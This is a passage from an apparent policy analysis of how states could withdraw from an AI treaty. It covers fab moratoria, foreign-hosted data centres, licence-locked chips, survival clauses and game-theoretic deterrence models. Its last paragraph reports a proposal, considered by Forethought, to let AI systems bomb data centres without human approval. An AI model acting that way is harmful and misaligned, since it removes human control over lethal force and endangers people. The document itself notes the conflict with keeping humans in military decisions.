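Under a moratorium, the owner could keep an unused fab ready to run, shut it down completely, or take it apart. By the earlier estimates, a well-maintained idle line could start processing wafers again in one to three months, while installing stored tools in an empty building would take one to two years. If the owner had destroyed the tools and foreign suppliers refused to replace them, the delay could be much longer.

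A treaty could let the state keep the building but require it to move one essential group of machines abroad, such as the lithography scanners. A fab can't make chips without them, and moving them would cost far less than demolishing everything. The state might replace them with scanners from another fab, so the rule would have to cover every fab with suitable machines.

Dismantling a fab is also easier to verify than idling it. Inspectors watch the dismantling once and then check satellite images for rebuilding, whereas an idle fab needs seals, cameras and visits for as long as the treaty lasts. But the machines are very expensive, and most advanced fabs also make chips for phones and servers. Few governments would destroy the machines for a treaty that might last only five years.

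Never building the extra fabs would be much cheaper. Critics and supporters of Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagree on this point. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly control the chip supply, place auditors in chip factories, and pause AI at about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. Computing power would keep growing during the pause.

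Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises that growth. It calculates that computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI could improve itself 25 times faster in 2033 than it would have without the extra chips, and about 600 times faster in 2040.

Forethought leans towards the reverse approach, which would ban new computing capacity and fab construction and let software improve slowly. A government can add fabs later if the ban proves too strict, but would struggle to remove fabs that had become valuable. However, better software can leak to secret projects much more easily than chips can. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall. But a limit on construction is clearly better for slowing a breakout from declared fabs.

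### Infrastructure in third countries

Scher and colleagues mention that states could move key AI infrastructure to other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. Plan A develops this idea. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's chips without attacking its home territory.

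Verification is fairly simple because the host and the rival can both keep inspectors at the site. The drawbacks are much greater, because the owner would depend on a foreign government for services its economy needed every day, and the host could seize the chips in a dispute unrelated to the treaty.

Putting data centres abroad would slow the use of existing chips, but would do less to stop a state with fabs at home, because it could build a new data centre while its wafers were being processed. Moving the fabs abroad too would solve this problem, but equipping new ones takes years, and a state such as Taiwan would give up its most important industry. Plan A instead keeps fabs in special zones that the rival could easily destroy.

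The arrangement is also more complicated with more than two powers. Forethought asks where Europe's data centres would go if Europe caught up. If some were near China and others near the United States, neither power alone could destroy them all, and Europe could work with either power against the other.

### Chips that stop without permission

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how licences could limit a chip's use. Each licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of operations. After doing that work, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another key. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve each licence, so that if a state left the treaty, the others could disable its chips by refusing to renew their licences.

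Each licence would have to allow very little computation, because 100,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in under three hours. Frequent renewals would protect better against breakout, but a fault in the renewal system could then leave hospitals and banks without AI within hours.

With a shut-off switch, by contrast, the chips run until someone sends a command to stop them. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the clusters. The state could block the command by cutting the network, as it could with a stop command to a chipmaking machine. Plan A therefore makes American chips depend on encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips on messages from the United States.

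Inspectors would have to confirm that every chip had a genuine lock and that nobody had tampered with it. Forethought warns that a state might secretly disable the locks before leaving the treaty. The state would have the chips in its own buildings, or at least within reach, for years, and it would have plenty of engineers to study them.

Locks on existing chips would not keep a fab from making new ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state with its own fabs could leave gradually in this way, though they think the delay would give others a chance to react. The length of the delay depends on the lock's design. If the lock were a separate chip, the state might leave it out. If it were part of the processor, engineers might have to change the layout and make new masks, which could take months. The treaty could increase this delay by allowing fabs to keep only the layout with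 the lock built in, but the state might hide a copy of the old one.

A treaty could also allow fabs to make only chips that are good at running AI models but poor at training them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that today's specialised chips could probably be adapted for training, so designers would have to create less adaptable ones. A fab that made these would have fewer chips useful for training in its pipeline when the state left the treaty, but it could switch to an ordinary accelerator as soon as it had masks for one.

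Locks can also help the state that leaves. If it has secretly learned to break them, it can use its chips freely as soon as it leaves, while its rivals' chips stay restricted under the old rules. If changing those rules requires every member's signature, the departing state can also block the change by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on automatic enforcement, because everyone could respond at once.

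### Obligations that survive withdrawal

A state that leaves a treaty is normally free of its future obligations, but a survival clause keeps some of them in force after exit. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in energy projects, a departing state must go on protecting existing investments for 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016. An oil company brought a claim against it in 2017, and in 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay about €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 on procedural grounds, but Italy still had to defend the case long after its exit.

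The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a narrower survival rule. A state that is fighting a war when its 12 months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. An AI treaty could include the same rule, since governments would be especially tempted to leave during a conflict.

American nuclear cooperation agreements are probably a better model for chipmaking equipment. They keep safeguards on supplied material and equipment even after the agreements end, and let the United States demand the return of both if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its international safeguards. Toolmakers could sell scanners on similar terms. A buyer would have to keep each machine under monitoring for as long as the machine exists, and return it if the buyer's government left the treaty.

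The clause would give suppliers a legal reason to stop servicing a scanner that a government refused to return, and other states a legal reason to refuse chips made with it. It would also protect toolmakers from claims that they had broken their contracts. No court could make a determined government return the scanner, so the clause would help most against a government that still wants to trade and add almost nothing against one that has accepted full isolation.

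### Would any state surrender its fabs as it left?

The most obvious objection to Article XV is that a state wouldn't obey it. A government that thought its supreme interests were in danger would be especially unlikely to give up its best technology. If it refused, the fabs would not be surrendered, and the 12 months would probably be lost too.

Scher and colleagues rely on the other parties' response rather than on the clause alone. Article XII of their draft allows protective actions against any state, member or not, if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Except in emergencies, other governments must first use milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may then sabotage AI projects by cyberattack, seize chip clusters or bomb AI hardware. They must state publicly what would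 make them stop. Article XV states that cooperating would help a departing state avoid these responses.

The drafter who doubted the withdrawal terms also thought a state would lose more than it gained by leaving, because countries worried about superintelligence would keep AI chips from outsiders or disrupt their projects. The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, fabs and cloud computing can deter states outside it.

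This is a fairly good answer if the departing state is small and buys its chips abroad, but it is much weaker if the state supplies the coalition. If Taiwan left, the remaining members would lose most of their supply of advanced processors. If the United States left, they would lose many of their toolmakers and the country with most of the world's AI computing power. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so threats to bomb their fabs would be dangerous to carry out.

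Another gap in Article XII is that the promise not to retaliate against proper protective actions binds only members. A state that had completed its withdrawal could treat an attack on its fabs as an act of war.

The clause could be useful even if the state ignored it. If the treaty required the state to hand over its first chips within a month of giving notice, for example, a refusal would quickly show that it did not intend to comply. Other governments could then begin to respond 11 months before the notice period ended.

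### Would states accept such terms?

Physical limits affect states very differently. Custody of DUV modules would mainly hurt China, while limits on packaging would mainly hurt the United States. A cap on imported memory would barely affect South Korea, and a state without fabs would lose nothing by accepting any limit on them. Negotiators would therefore have to balance several terms, and each government would try to protect its own strengths.

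Terms that look equal may still favour one side. In Plan A, the United States and China are also allowed to keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they had before the deal. Forethought calculates that if they destroyed each other's data centres in 2040, China would go from having about half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. This would give China less reason to start destroying data centres, even if the United States had broken the deal.

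Under Article XV, the Executive Council has to approve whoever takes over a departing state's equipment. The United States and China are the Council's first members, so a smaller country might reasonably doubt that the clause would ever apply to either of them.

Harsh exit terms could also keep states from joining. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke also thinks they are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A state that would lose its fabs by giving notice has a strong reason not to give it and might prepare secretly instead, which would increase P.

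The earlier formula shows how much this matters. With B at 10 and P at 6, the average time from the announcement, or from an exit without one, to the cluster is:

average time = 4 + N × q

where q is the chance that the state honours the notice period. If it has a 90 percent chance of honouring four months' notice but only a 30 percent chance of honouring 12, both clauses give an average of 7.6 months. The longer period is therefore worth having unless it makes compliance less than a third as likely. A demand to surrender every fab could easily have that effect, while a demand for a year's warning alone probably wouldn't. This suggests separating the two, with a long notice period that states can tolerate and physical limits that are already in place when notice begins.

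Some states might stay in a treaty without harsh terms. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, two rivals each value winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power. Even if leaving first gave a state a 75 percent chance of winning, a perceived 10 percent risk of catastrophe could keep both in the agreement. The result depends on both governments believing in that risk, and a new leader might not.

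### What could others do with the extra time?

Sanctions and supply cut-offs would be the natural first response, and they work best if governments prepare them before a state gives notice. Toolmakers would need to know which parts to stop shipping, and memory makers which orders to cancel. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a member that later decides to break them. A notice period of several months would let the remaining members replace whatever the departing state supplied. They could also use the time to offer concessions, which might work better before the state had felt the full consequences of leaving.

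An attack on the fabs could delay production for years, because advanced fabs take that long to build and equip. A government would probably be more willing to attack a few weeks before the first cluster was ready than a year earlier, when talks might still succeed. A longer breakout could therefore make war less likely at first without removing the danger.

Other states could also race. Gan works out when a threat to do so is credible. After one country resumes AI development, its rival gains from resuming too if:

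(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > extra cost + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

Z is the value of controlling advanced AI, χ is the rival's share of that control in a race, and Y is the value of survival, not counting control. The chance of catastrophe is p₁ if one country races and p₂ if both do. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the left side (0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2) exceeds the right side (0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8), so the rival would race.

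If the rival cared more about survival, so that Y were 4 instead of 1, the right side would be 1.4 and the rival would do better to hold back. A government that joined the treaty because it feared extinction might therefore be unable to make a convincing threat to race, and would then need sanctions or force to deter others from leaving. A government that did race would increase the danger the treaty was meant to prevent, and extra warning would give that government a better start.

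Forethought doubts that governments would destroy data centres rather than race. If the United States broke Plan A, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and compete. Destroying data centres would cause immediate economic losses, and the fabs would have to be destroyed too, or the United States could soon replace the chips. Companies would lobby hard against the destruction, and a few days of hesitation might be too long.

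One remedy Forethought considers is letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would conflict with the understanding Bessent described in November 2026, under which humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI. A longer breakout time would make such automation less necessary, because leaders would have months instead of days to decide.
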